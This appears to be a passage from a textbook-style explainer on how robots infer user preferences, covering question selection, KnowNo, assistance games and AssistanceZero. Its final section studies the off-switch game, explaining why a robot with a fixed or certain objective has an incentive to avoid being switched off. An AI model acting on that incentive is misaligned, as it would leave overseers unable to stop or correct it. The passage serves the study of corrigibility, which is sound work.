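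| Push | Height, tilt, distance and other features of motion | Properties of objects | Effort, at the right instant and within reach |
| Timing of a push | When behaviour became unacceptable | What the user wanted in its place, at least in detail | Nothing beyond the push |
| Scene edit | Which object or property mattered | Speed, posture and other features of motion | Time, and a virtual copy of the scene |
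| Language | Rules that cover objects not yet present | Exact amounts and boundaries | A few seconds, and finding the right words |

When a user wants fruit sorted by colour, it matters a great deal whether they tell the robot, show it or push its arm. Saying "Sort it by colour" takes two seconds and applies in every kitchen, provided the robot can connect the word to what its camera sees. A demonstration works if the fruit is varied enough for the robot to distinguish sorting by colour from sorting by type. A push doesn't work under Bajcsy and colleagues' interpretation, which bends the trajectory but keeps both ends fixed, so the user can change the apple's path but not which bowl it lands in. If the user instead wants soft fruit carried low and slowly, the ranking is reversed. One push shows the robot how low, which the user might struggle to give in centimetres.

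A robot can combine different signals from a user by multiplying their likelihoods, with a separate $\beta$ for each, since the same person may be precise in words and clumsy with a robot arm. This assumes the signals are independent once the purpose is fixed. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were the most informative signal early on, when the robot knew little, but comparisons became more informative later, when only fine distinctions remained.

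Users often choose how to give feedback, and Jeon and colleagues point out that this choice is also evidence of what they want. Someone who hits the off switch could have nudged the robot's arm or spoken to it instead, which suggests that a small correction would not have been enough.

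## Choosing what to ask the user, and when

A robot that only watches its user has to wait for the user to do something informative. In the banana kitchen, where sorting by colour and sorting by type look the same, that may never happen. Asking where a green apple goes would show which rule the user has in mind. But questions take up the user's time, and people answer some of them badly, so the robot needs a way to pick good questions and a rule for when not to ask. Active elicitation means choosing questions based on what their answers are expected to reveal.

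### Scoring a question before asking it

The robot first needs a measure of how unsure it is. The usual one is entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_p P(p)\log_2 P(p)$, which is zero when one purpose has all the probability and 2 bits when four purposes are equally likely. The expected information gain of a question $Q$ is the amount by which its answer $a$ should reduce that entropy on average:

$$I(p; a \mid Q) = H(p) - \sum_a P(a \mid Q)\, H(p \mid a, Q)$$

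The robot can compute this before it asks, by working out the belief that each possible answer would leave it with.

Suppose the user might sort fruit by colour, type, size or ripeness, each with probability 0.25. The robot could ask, "Will any fruit have to change bowls as it ripens?" Somebody sorting by colour or ripeness should say yes, since a green banana turns yellow, and somebody sorting by type or size should say no. Each answer fits two of the four purposes, so a reliable answer reduces the robot's uncertainty from 2 bits to 1. But the question takes some thought. If the user answers correctly only 80% of the time, the probability of each purpose that fits the answer rises to 0.4, and the probability of each of the others falls to 0.1. The robot's uncertainty is then 1.72 bits, a reduction of only 0.28.

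A user can answer "Are you sorting by colour?" without thinking. The question separates one of the four purposes from the other three, so the answer identifies the purpose a quarter of the time and otherwise leaves three possibilities. On average, it gives 0.81 bits of information. This easier question is the better choice unless the user can answer the harder one correctly about 97% of the time.

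### From volume removal to easy questions

Earlier methods had no way to notice that a question was hard. In 2017 Sadigh and colleagues chose questions by volume removal, which looks for the answer expected to eliminate the most probability from the candidate reward functions. The score works out as

$$1 - \sum_a P(a \mid Q)^2$$

where $P(a \mid Q)$ is the probability of an answer averaged over all the purposes. It depends only on how unpredictable the answer is, and a confused user's answer is very unpredictable.

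| Question | Volume removal | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Splits two and two, always answered correctly | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| Splits two and two, answered correctly 80% of the time | 0.5 | 0.28 bits |
| Splits one and three, always answered correctly | 0.375 | 0.81 bits |
| Offers two identical options | 0.5 | 0 bits |

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proved that a question with identical options always achieves the highest possible volume-removal score. Volume removal had worked in practice only because the search for the best question usually stopped at a good one. Even then, the options tended to be nearly identical. For example, a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, with possible speeds from 0 to 10 metres per second, would ask whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1.

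They proposed information gain instead, which they rewrote as a difference between two uncertainties:

$$I(p; a \mid Q) = H(a \mid Q) - \sum_p P(p)\, H(a \mid p, Q)$$

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the user will answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the user's purpose, which is high when the user can hardly tell the options apart. The best question is therefore one whose answer the robot can't predict and the user finds obvious.

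Bıyık and colleagues tried both methods on 15 people with two simulated robots and on 12 people with a real one. Each participant answered 30 questions, half from each method, without knowing which was which. Participants found the information-gain questions significantly easier, and in the two simulated tasks they preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions. A longer follow-up, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), found that information gain cut wrong answers most in the early questions, when mistakes slow learning most.

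Finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable, so the robot picks one question at a time. Bıyık and colleagues show that, when the list of possible questions is finite, a robot choosing this way needs at most about three times as many questions to gather 95% of the information in the best possible sequence.

### Asking about what the user forgot to teach

Choosing questions by information gain depends on the robot's belief accurately reflecting what it doesn't know. Someone teaching a robot to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping the mug away from the laptop and ignore how close it passes to a person. The robot may then form a confident but wrong belief about that distance and use its first questions to correct it.

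*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) corrects the robot's belief about what the user wants before the robot asks any questions. The method uses the demonstrations and a language model to judge which features the user taught well, which they neglected and which are irrelevant to the task. The robot keeps its belief about the first group, discards what it inferred about the neglected features, and assumes the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It then chooses questions by information gain, which leads it to ask about the neglected features. In simulation, the learned behaviour earned 13% more reward after five questions than with ordinary active learning, and 30.8% more in the best case.

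The robot can also tell the user which feature it is unsure about. In a study of 12 people, naming the feature and using the repaired belief each improved what the robot learned. Naming the feature also made the questions easier and reduced the workload. However, the study gave the robot the correct diagnosis, which a robot at home would have to estimate. Some participants disliked being told what to focus on, and one wasn't sure how to weigh the named feature against the others. In simulations where the user had neglected only one feature, performance peaked after a few guided questions and then declined, because the answers didn't show how to weigh that feature against the rest.

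### When an answer is worth the interruption

Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's information gain and have the robot stop when even the best question scores below zero. They prove that this is the optimal time to stop, since later questions can't be expected to make up the loss. With a penalty of 0.3 bits per question, our robot would ask about colour but not about ripening. The penalty is hard to set because nobody knows how many bits would justify a minute of their time, and some information is useless.

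A more direct approach is to ask what the robot would do differently. Let $V(x)$ be the value of arrangement $x$ to the user and $c$ the cost of asking. The robot should ask when

$$\sum_a P(a \mid Q)\,\max_x \mathbb{E}[V(x) \mid a] \;-\; c \;>\; \max_x \mathbb{E}[V(x)]$$

The left side is the expected result of acting after the user answers, and the right side is the expected result of acting now. Suppose the user sorts either by colour or by type, and the robot asks which. An arrangement is worth 1 if it fits the user's purpose and 0 if it doesn't.

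| Kitchen | Belief in "by colour" | User answers correctly | Information gain | Value of the answer, before cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pear kitchen | 0.50 | Always | 1 bit | 0.50 |
| Pear kitchen | 0.50 | 80% of the time | 0.28 bits | 0.30 |
| Pear kitchen | 0.88 | 80% of the time | 0.12 bits | 0 |
| Banana kitchen | 0.50 | Always | 1 bit | 0 |

In the third row, an answer of "by type" would lower the belief in "by colour" only to 0.65, so the robot would sort by colour whatever the user said. In the banana kitchen, one arrangement satisfies both purposes, but an answer would still be useful next week if the user buys pears. A robot that is learning a lasting mission should count such later tasks, which the formula above leaves out.

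*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) builds this kind of calculation into a language-model assistant called REVOIR. The language model generates possible intentions, predicts the user's answer under each, and scores the action that would follow. The paper tests REVOIR in a text simulation of household cooking, where all the users are simulated and have hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk. When given examples of other users, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59% of the preferences. A model that other researchers had fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also beat a policy of always asking by about six points.

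If a user can easily say "not there", a robot may learn as much by putting down one apple as by asking a question. In a separate test on ambiguous written queries, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let users correct the assistant afterwards. REVOIR then asked less and needed fewer clarifications in total, counting the corrections, while the other methods needed more. Acting first works for placing apples, but it would be a poor way to find out whether a vase is valuable, because the robot could break it.

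The penalty for asking a question also depends on how recently the robot asked the last one. In the cooking system of Ghose and colleagues, the penalty jumps after each question and then falls steadily to a minimum. The robot asks when the entropy of its belief about the dish exceeds this penalty, scaled up for the number of dishes still possible. This rule uses the robot's uncertainty rather than how much the best available question would help, so the robot could ask a question even when it has little to gain from the answer.

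### KnowNo: asking when more than one action is plausible

Language models can be confidently wrong, which makes their stated confidence a poor guide to when to ask. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, dealt with this in a system called KnowNo. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns unreliable confidence scores into sets of options with a controlled error rate. To aim for 85% success:

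1. The researchers collect 400 example scenarios and label the correct next action in each. A language model proposes four actions, the system adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each of the five a probability.
2. Each scenario gets a score of one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct action. A high score means the model thought the right answer unlikely.
3. The researchers rank the scores from low to high and take the one in position $\lceil 401 \times 0.85 \rceil = 341$. Call it $\hat q$.
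4. In a new scene, the robot keeps every action with a probability of at least $1 - \hat q$. If one remains, it carries that action out. If more than one remains, it asks the user to choose among them.

Suppose $\hat q$ is 0.8, so an action needs a probability of at least 0.2 to pass. If the user says "Sort the fruit", the language model gives 0.55 to sorting by colour, 0.30 to sorting by type and 0.05 to each of the other actions. Two actions pass, so the robot asks the user which to do. If the user says "Sort the fruit by colour", the model gives 0.9 to sorting by colour. Only that action passes, so the robot does it without asking.

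The method works because a new scenario from the same source is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so its score falls at or below position 341 with a probability of at least 341/401, or 85%. Whenever it does, the set contains the correct action. This probability is an average over new draws of the calibration examples as well as new scenarios. To reuse one set of 400 examples, Ren and colleagues tighten the threshold slightly, so that the 85% guarantee holds for 99% of the sets they might have drawn.

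With 99% confidence in the calibration set, the robot is guaranteed to complete at least 85% of new tasks. This guarantee holds however badly the language model judges its own confidence, because a worse model leads to more questions. But it requires new scenarios to come from the same distribution as the calibration examples, and the user to pick the correct action whenever the robot offers it. The text given to the language model must also describe the scene correctly, and the robot must be able to carry out the plan. The 85% is an average over scenarios, so a household with unusual habits could see far more failures even if the robot met the overall figure.

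| Test on real robots, 2023 | Target | Correct plans | Tasks completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting toy food, never asking | None | 41% | 38% | Never |
| Office kitchen, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Office kitchen, never asking | None | 62% | 51% | Never |

In the office kitchen, the plans met the target, but the robot completed only 76% of tasks because it sometimes failed to carry out the plans. In the food-sorting test, a person had to help at least once in 92% of trials. Simpler ways of building the set needed even more help to reach the same planning success. These figures depend on the language models of 2023, so they are a poor guide to how often a robot would need to ask today.

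Labelling 400 examples took the researchers an hour and a half, or four hours for multi-step tasks. They suggest that a robot could collect these labels from its own user, but the user would then have to answer hundreds of questions before the guarantee applied. In multi-step tasks, each scene also depends on what the robot did before. KnowNo handles this by calibrating on whole sequences, using the lowest probability given to a correct action at any step. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, still considers the method's statistical assumption less plausible for sequential decisions.

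Later systems try to ask less often, or to ask for the right kind of help. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the language model to shrink the sets, so the robot needs help less often. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops the assumption that the robot can do whatever the user chooses. Its robot predicts the results of ten possible movements, and a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, judges which fit the instruction. If several different outcomes remain plausible, the robot asks what the user meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take the controls and show it the movement.

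In Yuan and colleagues' tests on two tasks with a real arm, people had to step in for 5 to 6% of each run when the robot could ask spoken questions. They stepped in for 6 to 10% when they watched and intervened as they saw fit, and for 16 to 26% when the robot called for help because several copies of its controller disagreed. The tests count a spoken question as a single time step, which favors a system that talks. On ambiguous instructions, the system's success rate was 15 percentage points higher than that of a version without calibration and questions.

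### Questions written by language models

A language model can phrase any question fluently, but it is not a good judge of when to ask. Yuan and colleagues found that prompting the model to reason step by step made it find ambiguity almost everywhere, with clarification rates near 100%. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let reasoning models decide whether to ask, the models asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased. The set-ups differ a good deal, but extra reasoning did not produce a sensible rate of asking in either.

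Controlling the choice of question from outside the model also helps. A robot told to "bring me a book" when several lie on a shelf has to find out which one. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain*, calculate which visible attribute best separates the candidates and have the model ask about it. When attributes tie, the system picks the one people remember most easily. The researchers had asked 1,200 people to look at an object, close the picture and rank its attributes. Printed text and colour ranked near the top for most objects, and size ranked last for all of them.

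| How the system chose the question | Correct object found | Average rank for ease (1 is best, 3 is worst) |
|---|---|---|
| Model asked freely | 79.4% | 2.67 |
| Model picked one attribute | 73.7% | 1.97 |
| Information gain, with ties broken by memorability | 88.5% | 1.36 |

When the model was free to word its own question, it would list some of the books and end with "Which one should I bring?" The controlled version asked whether the user wanted the red, orange or white one. Terashima and colleagues credit both the information-gain calculation and the memory ranking, but they didn't test the calculation alone, so we don't know how much the ranking contributed. The test also allowed only one question per scene, used pictures in place of a robot and left out objects the model had failed to detect.

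Choosing among visible objects is easier than interpreting a request such as "clean this room", which has no list of candidates to divide up. *CLARA* (2026) describes a dialogue that narrows such a request down to a specific picture of the finished room.

### What it costs people to be asked

A robot that chooses questions by information gain alone doesn't account for the user getting tired. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) studied how people with paralysis could tell an assistive robot what they prefer. Pairwise comparisons caused severe fatigue, and participants completed only about 41 in the 30 minutes allowed, close to the minimum the learning method required. Commenting freely, in speech or text, was less demanding on every measure of workload.

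Choosing when to ask involves a trade-off between interrupting users and relying on their memory. In *EgoAsk* (2026), people taught a household robot about their belongings. When they led the teaching, they had to notice the gaps in the robot's knowledge themselves. Questions from the robot spared them that work, but asking during the task scored highest for interruption, at 3.20, compared with 2.52 for user-led teaching and 2.28 for questions after the task. When the robot waited until the end, people had to recall the situation it was asking about.

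*PACT* (2026) offers a single measure for this trade-off, which divides the share of steps on which the robot helped correctly by one plus the number of questions per step. A robot that is right on 90% of steps and asks a question on every other step scores 0.6, the same as one that is right on 60% and never asks. The measure counts every question equally, but earlier work by Cakmak and Thomaz, cited in *Knowing When to Yield* (2026), showed that different types of question burden people to different degrees.

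### Careless answers and undecided users

Most of these results, including KnowNo's guarantee, assume a cooperative user who knows the answer. If the robot asks in 67% of tasks and the user picks the wrong action one time in ten, KnowNo's guaranteed success rate falls from 85% to about 78%. Repeating the question helps if the mistake was a slip, but a user who misunderstood the question will probably misunderstand it again.

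Tests can include the risk that a user's answer is unhelpful or wrong. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026), a simulated person told the robot the true cause of its failure 80% of the time, gave an unhelpful reply 15% of the time and named a wrong cause in the remaining 5%. If every answer had been correct, the test would have guaranteed that asking helped. *Knowing When to Yield* goes further by having the system choose whether to question the speaker or check the world before it accepts a correction. A robot can check a factual claim, such as which cupboard holds the bowls, by looking, but it can't check that way whether its user prefers fruit sorted by colour.

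Some users haven't decided what they want. Bıyık and colleagues had participants rank the features before the questions began, to encourage consistent answers, but an ordinary household would skip that step. An undecided user who has to choose between two arrangements will pick one more or less at random, and a robot that considers only "by colour" and "by type" as possible preferences will treat the choice as evidence for one of them. The robot also needs to consider "no preference" and give the user a way to say so.

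Bıyık and colleagues therefore let users answer "about equal", which reduced the number of wrong answers in their simulations. Under their model and settings, a user who values both arrangements equally gives that answer 46% of the time, while one who prefers an arrangement as strongly as the fruit-sorting user in the earlier examples gives it 22% of the time. Hearing "about equal" thus roughly doubles the odds that the user has no preference. Once the robot is confident of that, it can stop asking and sort the fruit whichever way is quickest.

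## Learning the purpose while helping: assistance games

So far, the robot has used one rule to interpret the user's actions and another to decide when to ask. An assistance game combines interpreting, asking and doing the task into one problem. The user and the robot act in the same environment and share one reward function, but only the user knows it at the start. The robot can't reliably earn a high reward without finding out what the user wants, so its best plan includes as much watching, waiting and asking as the task justifies.

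### One reward function, known to one player

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined the game by these parts:

- a set of world states $s$, which both players observe
- a set of actions for the user, $a^H$, and another for the robot, $a^R$
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions
- a parameter $\theta$ that stands for what the user wants, which only the user observes
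- a reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, which both players receive
- a starting distribution over states and values of $\theta$, which both players know
- a discount factor $\gamma$, which makes later rewards count for less.

The best pair of policies is the one that maximises the expected total

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\Big]$$

In the fruit example, $\theta$ is either "by colour" or "by type".

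A robot using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning could watch someone make coffee every morning, adopt that person's reward function and end up trying to get coffee for itself. In an assistance game, the robot's objective is always to earn reward for the user, and it learns what that reward depends on.

In this model, a question is an action like any other, with a penalty and a result, so the robot needs no separate rule for asking. In the pear kitchen, the robot can put the red apple in the left bowl and the green pear in the right without knowing the user's purpose, since both purposes allow it. Only the green apple is in doubt. If a correct arrangement is worth 1, guessing is worth 0.5 on average. Asking is worth 0.9 if the penalty for a question is 0.1, and leaving the apple for the user is worth 0.8 if the penalty for their effort is 0.2, so the robot should ask. But if the user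 is already reaching for the apple, watching has almost no penalty and becomes the best choice.

The user also has a reason to teach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a workshop that makes paperclips, worth $\theta$ each, and staples, worth $1-\theta$ each. The user makes two items while the robot watches, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If $\theta$ is 0.49, a user who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02, and the robot would follow with 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the user makes one of each instead, their two items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. In the best solution, the user makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, while somebody working alone would do so only at exactly 0.5.

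Designers should therefore expect experienced users to give demonstrations that aren't the most efficient way to do the task. In a simulated navigation task with 500 reward functions, the robot estimated the reward better and lost less reward afterwards when it learned from demonstrations chosen to be instructive than when it learned from an expert who ignored it.

### Why the best solution is hard to compute

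When two cooperating players have different information, the time needed to find their best joint policy can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the problem. Assistance games are easier because the user's only private information is $\theta$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an imaginary coordinator could solve the game as a single-player problem, and that the robot needs to track only the current state and its belief about $\theta$.

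However, the coordinator has to specify what the user would do under every possible purpose. With three actions and ten purposes, there are $3^{10}$, or 59,049, possible plans for the user at every step. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed this exponential factor by using the fact that the user has full information. Their method also allows for users who aren't perfectly rational. But the robot still has to plan over all the beliefs it might come to hold, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, consider this too slow to do while it works.

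The coordinator also decides in advance how the two players will interpret each other. Nobody can program a user, so a real user and robot have to reach a shared convention some other way.

### Users who teach and robots that expect it

A pedagogic user chooses actions partly to show the robot what the user wants. A pragmatic robot takes this into account when interpreting those actions. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show what can go wrong if the robot instead assumes that the user acts as they would alone.

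In their example, a user and a robot are building a shape out of blocks. Two blocks already form a stack, and each player has one left to place, with the user going first. The low shape needs both remaining blocks at the side of the stack, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Somebody who wants the low shape has to place their block at the side. Somebody who wants the tall shape could start with either position, so the robot expects them to choose the side half the time. If the robot's belief in the low shape was $b$, a block at the side raises it to

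$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

A belief of 0.2 therefore rises only to 0.33. The robot still considers the tall shape more likely, so it puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. If the user puts their block on top instead, the robot becomes certain of the tall shape and completes it with a block at the side. Whenever $b$ is below one third, the user has no move that leads to the low shape.

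Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this limit an inference ceiling. A more reliable user can't raise it, because the formula already assumes a user who never makes a mistake. The ceiling appears whenever every good move for the user's purpose is also good for a rival purpose. If there are $k$ good moves for the user's purpose and $m$ for the rival, one move can raise a belief of $b$ in the user's purpose to at most $mb/(mb + k(1-b))$. In the earlier example, two arrangements satisfy "by colour" and all eight satisfy "anywhere, as long as it's in a bowl", so a single demonstration can raise a belief of 0.5 in "by colour" to at most 0.8.

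Their method, Pragmatic-Pedagogic Best Response, removes the ceiling by having the robot reason about a user who anticipates its responses:

1. It begins with a user who acts as if alone.
2. It works out how a naive robot, which assumes that kind of user, would respond to each move, with some randomness in its responses.
3. For each purpose, it works out which move would be best for a user who expects those responses.
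4. It interprets the real user's move as the choice of this more sophisticated user.

With $b$ at 0.2 and a moderate amount of randomness, the naive robot would follow a block at the side with another at the side 34% of the time, and a block on top with another on top 12% of the time. A user who wants the tall shape would therefore get it 66% of the time by starting at the side and 88% of the time by starting on top, so they should start on top. A user who wants the low shape can get it only by starting at the side. The robot can therefore tell from the first move which shape the user wants, and complete it. This depends on the randomness, because if the naive robot always took its best action, both first moves would be equally good for the tall shape and the user would have no reason to prefer one.

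The robot becomes certain only if the user always picks the better move. By the same formulas, a user with reliability $\beta = 2$ raises the robot's belief from 0.2 to 0.42, which still leads to the wrong shape. With $\beta = 5$, the belief rises to 0.71.

The method is guaranteed to find the best solution in what Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call action-separable games. In these games, a user teaching the robot has a different set of best moves for each purpose, with no overlap between sets, and loses nothing by choosing one of these moves. The robot can then resolve its uncertainty in one step, with computing time proportional to the number of purposes times the number of moves available to each player. If one move is best for two purposes, the method does not produce a solution. The only demonstration so far is the block-building case, which they calculated without human participants.

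### What happens if users don't teach

A robot that assumes people are teaching it can read too much into an ordinary action. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) give the example of a robot learning whether it may walk on the grass. It sees someone take the pavement. A pedagogic user who didn't mind the grass would have walked on it to show that this was allowed, so a pragmatic robot concludes that the grass is off limits. But a user who was taking any short route might have picked the pavement by chance.

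Milli and Dragan proved that this mistake is at least as costly as the opposite one. Let $H_0$ be a user who acts as if alone and $R_0$ the robot that responds best to that user. Let $H_1$ be a user who adapts to $R_0$, and $R_1$ the robot that responds best to $H_1$. Their shared payoffs $U$ then satisfy

$$U(H_0,R_1) \le U(H_0,R_0) \le U(H_1,R_0) \le U(H_1,R_1)$$

The outer inequalities hold because each robot is the best response to the user it assumes. The middle one holds because a user who adapts to a robot does at least as well with it as a user who does not adapt. A pragmatic robot can therefore achieve the best result with the user it assumes, but it risks the worst result with the other kind of user.

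The block-building case follows this pattern. Suppose 20% of users want the low shape, the robot knows this, and nobody makes careless mistakes.

| Share of users who get the shape they want | User teaches | User acts as if alone |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic robot | 100% | 60% |
| Robot that assumes the user acts as if alone | 80% | 80% |

The pragmatic robot fails with half of the non-teaching users who want the tall shape, because that half happens to start at the side. It performs better overall if more than half of all users teach.

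Milli and Dragan tested the theory with data from 60 people, who moved through a grid of tiles in three colours, each colour either safe or penalised. Some people earned points only for their own route, while others also earned points for how well a learner did after watching them. The literal robot, which assumes users act as if alone, did significantly better with people who were teaching than the pragmatic robot did with people who weren't. Even with people who were teaching, the literal robot did slightly better than the pragmatic one, though not significantly.

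Part of the explanation is that only 70% of the people asked to teach behaved more like the pedagogic model than the literal one. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90% and the literal robot's hardly changed. That drop accounts for only some of the gap, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways. A more accurate model of behaviour might not help. Milli and Dragan constructed a case in which the model that better predicts people's actions is worse at inferring their purposes.

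Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot gives its user more control, whether or not its model is accurate. In the block-building case, a user who accidentally gets the low shape from the pragmatic robot can start on top next time, but no move will get the low shape from the literal robot. This is a good argument for robots that people use repeatedly and for mistakes they can undo. It is weaker for a single, high-stakes task with a stranger. Nobody has yet tested the new method with people.

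### AssistanceZero: helping to build a house

Earlier experiments with assistance games used small grids and around ten possible purposes. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the building game Minecraft with more than $10^{400}$ possible purposes. A user and an assistant build a house in a space of 11 by 10 by 10 positions, each of which holds one of ten block types, including air. Only the user can see the plan. The pair gains a point for every block placed or removed correctly and loses one for every mistake.

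An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, barely helped the user. It had to learn both to predict the house the user wanted and to act on its predictions, using a reward that also depended on the user's actions. Early in training, most of its blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant would gain by stopping the user from placing blocks and placing them itself.

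AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. It extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by searching through possible moves. AlphaZero's search requires the reward and next state that follow each move, but in an assistance game these depend on the hidden plan and on what the user does next. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network with four outputs: promising actions for the assistant, the expected future reward, the probable block type at every position, and the user's probable next action. The search uses the last two to estimate the reward and next state.

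Training also requires a simulated user. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions and trained a network to imitate them. The table shows how the assistants did with this simulated user on houses not used in training.

| Assistant | Share of house completed | User's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
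| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

AssistanceZero did just as well when it chose actions directly from the trained network, without searching. The gain over PPO therefore came from better training rather than extra computation during the game.

The imitation model built more slowly than real people, so Laidlaw and colleagues combined it with search to make a simulated user that built at a realistic pace. They trained a new assistant with this user. With the assistant's help, the simulated user needed 179 actions instead of 245. An assistant trained to copy an expert human helper only reduced the number to 241.

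In the human study, each participant built the same house five times, once for practice and then under four conditions in random order. Participants needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On a five-point scale, they rated its helpfulness at 3.1, compared with 1.7 for the assistant that copied an expert and 4.0 for a real expert. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When it had built a wall too high and the participant broke one or two of the extra blocks, the assistant removed others.

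This is good evidence that a machine can learn to help even when there are too many possible purposes to check one by one. But in Minecraft the assistant can see every block exactly, and the training houses came with complete plans. A household robot would need similar data about what people want in their homes, and a realistic model of how they act.

### Algorithms with a guarantee

AssistanceZero works well in tests, but there is no guarantee that its policy is close to optimal. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) provides the first efficient learning algorithms with such a guarantee, for a simpler game that the user and assistant play repeatedly. In each round, the user observes a preference and acts. The assistant sees the action, responds, and learns how much reward the pair received. The preference may change from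 round to round, but not in response to either player's actions.

With ten preferences and five actions for each player, even this game has $5^{15}$, or about 30 billion, joint policies. The algorithms avoid searching them all by using submodularity, a form of diminishing returns that lets them build a good policy piece by piece. The user's algorithm rarely changes strategy, which gives the assistant's algorithm time to adapt.

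Over many rounds, the pair's average reward approaches at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. The total shortfall from that level grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$ after $T$ rounds, or as $\sqrt{T}$ if the players share a code for interpreting sequences of actions. Halving the average shortfall per round takes about 16 times as many rounds without the code and four times as many with it. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage in every game unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most researchers believe is false.

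This limit applies to the worst case, so it doesn't conflict with the exact solutions that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac found for a narrower class of games. The guarantee also requires the user to follow a prescribed algorithm, which people at home won't do.

### Why an uncertain robot accepts being stopped

A robot with a fixed objective has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked whether uncertainty about the objective changes this. Their robot is considering an action worth $U$ to the user, but doesn't know $U$. It can act without asking the user, switch itself off for a reward of zero, or announce the action and wait for the user to either allow it or switch the robot off.

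A rational user allows the action only when $U$ is positive. Waiting is therefore better than the robot's best alternative by

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],0)$$

The robot's expected gain from letting the user decide is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The robot loses nothing by learning from the user's decision, so it has no reason to disable the switch. This argument depends on the robot treating the user's decision to switch it off as evidence that the action is bad. If it treated being switched off as a random event, it would have no reason to allow it.

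Suppose the fruit robot is about to throw away a soft pear. Throwing it away is worth 1 if the user wants the pear gone and −3 if they were keeping it for a cake. The last column is for a user who makes the wrong decision 5% of the time.

| Belief that the user wants the pear gone | Act at once | Wait for a user who never errs | Wait for a user who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
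| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

At 0.80, the robot should wait for either user. At 0.99, it should act without waiting for the user who sometimes errs, and once it is certain, it gains nothing by waiting even for a user who never errs. Learning what the user wants therefore removes the robot's reason to accept being stopped. This is harmless if the robot has learned correctly, and can even be desirable. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off.

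For a bell-shaped belief with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, they show the balance exactly:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\, P(C)$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the user lets the action go ahead, and $\pi'(U)$ is how steeply that probability rises as the action gets better. $C$ is the event that the user overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait when it is less sure and when the user's decisions depend more closely on what is good for them.

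In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot produced the most value when its uncertainty about what the user wants matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made the robot easier to stop but less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from. A designer therefore can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible.

The robot must also represent its uncertainty explicitly to stay under the supervision of a user who sometimes errs, as Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) proved in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. The arm that Bajcsy and colleagues taught by pushing it kept only its best estimate of the user's weights, so uncertainty would give it no reason to accept being stopped.

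### When the incentive fails

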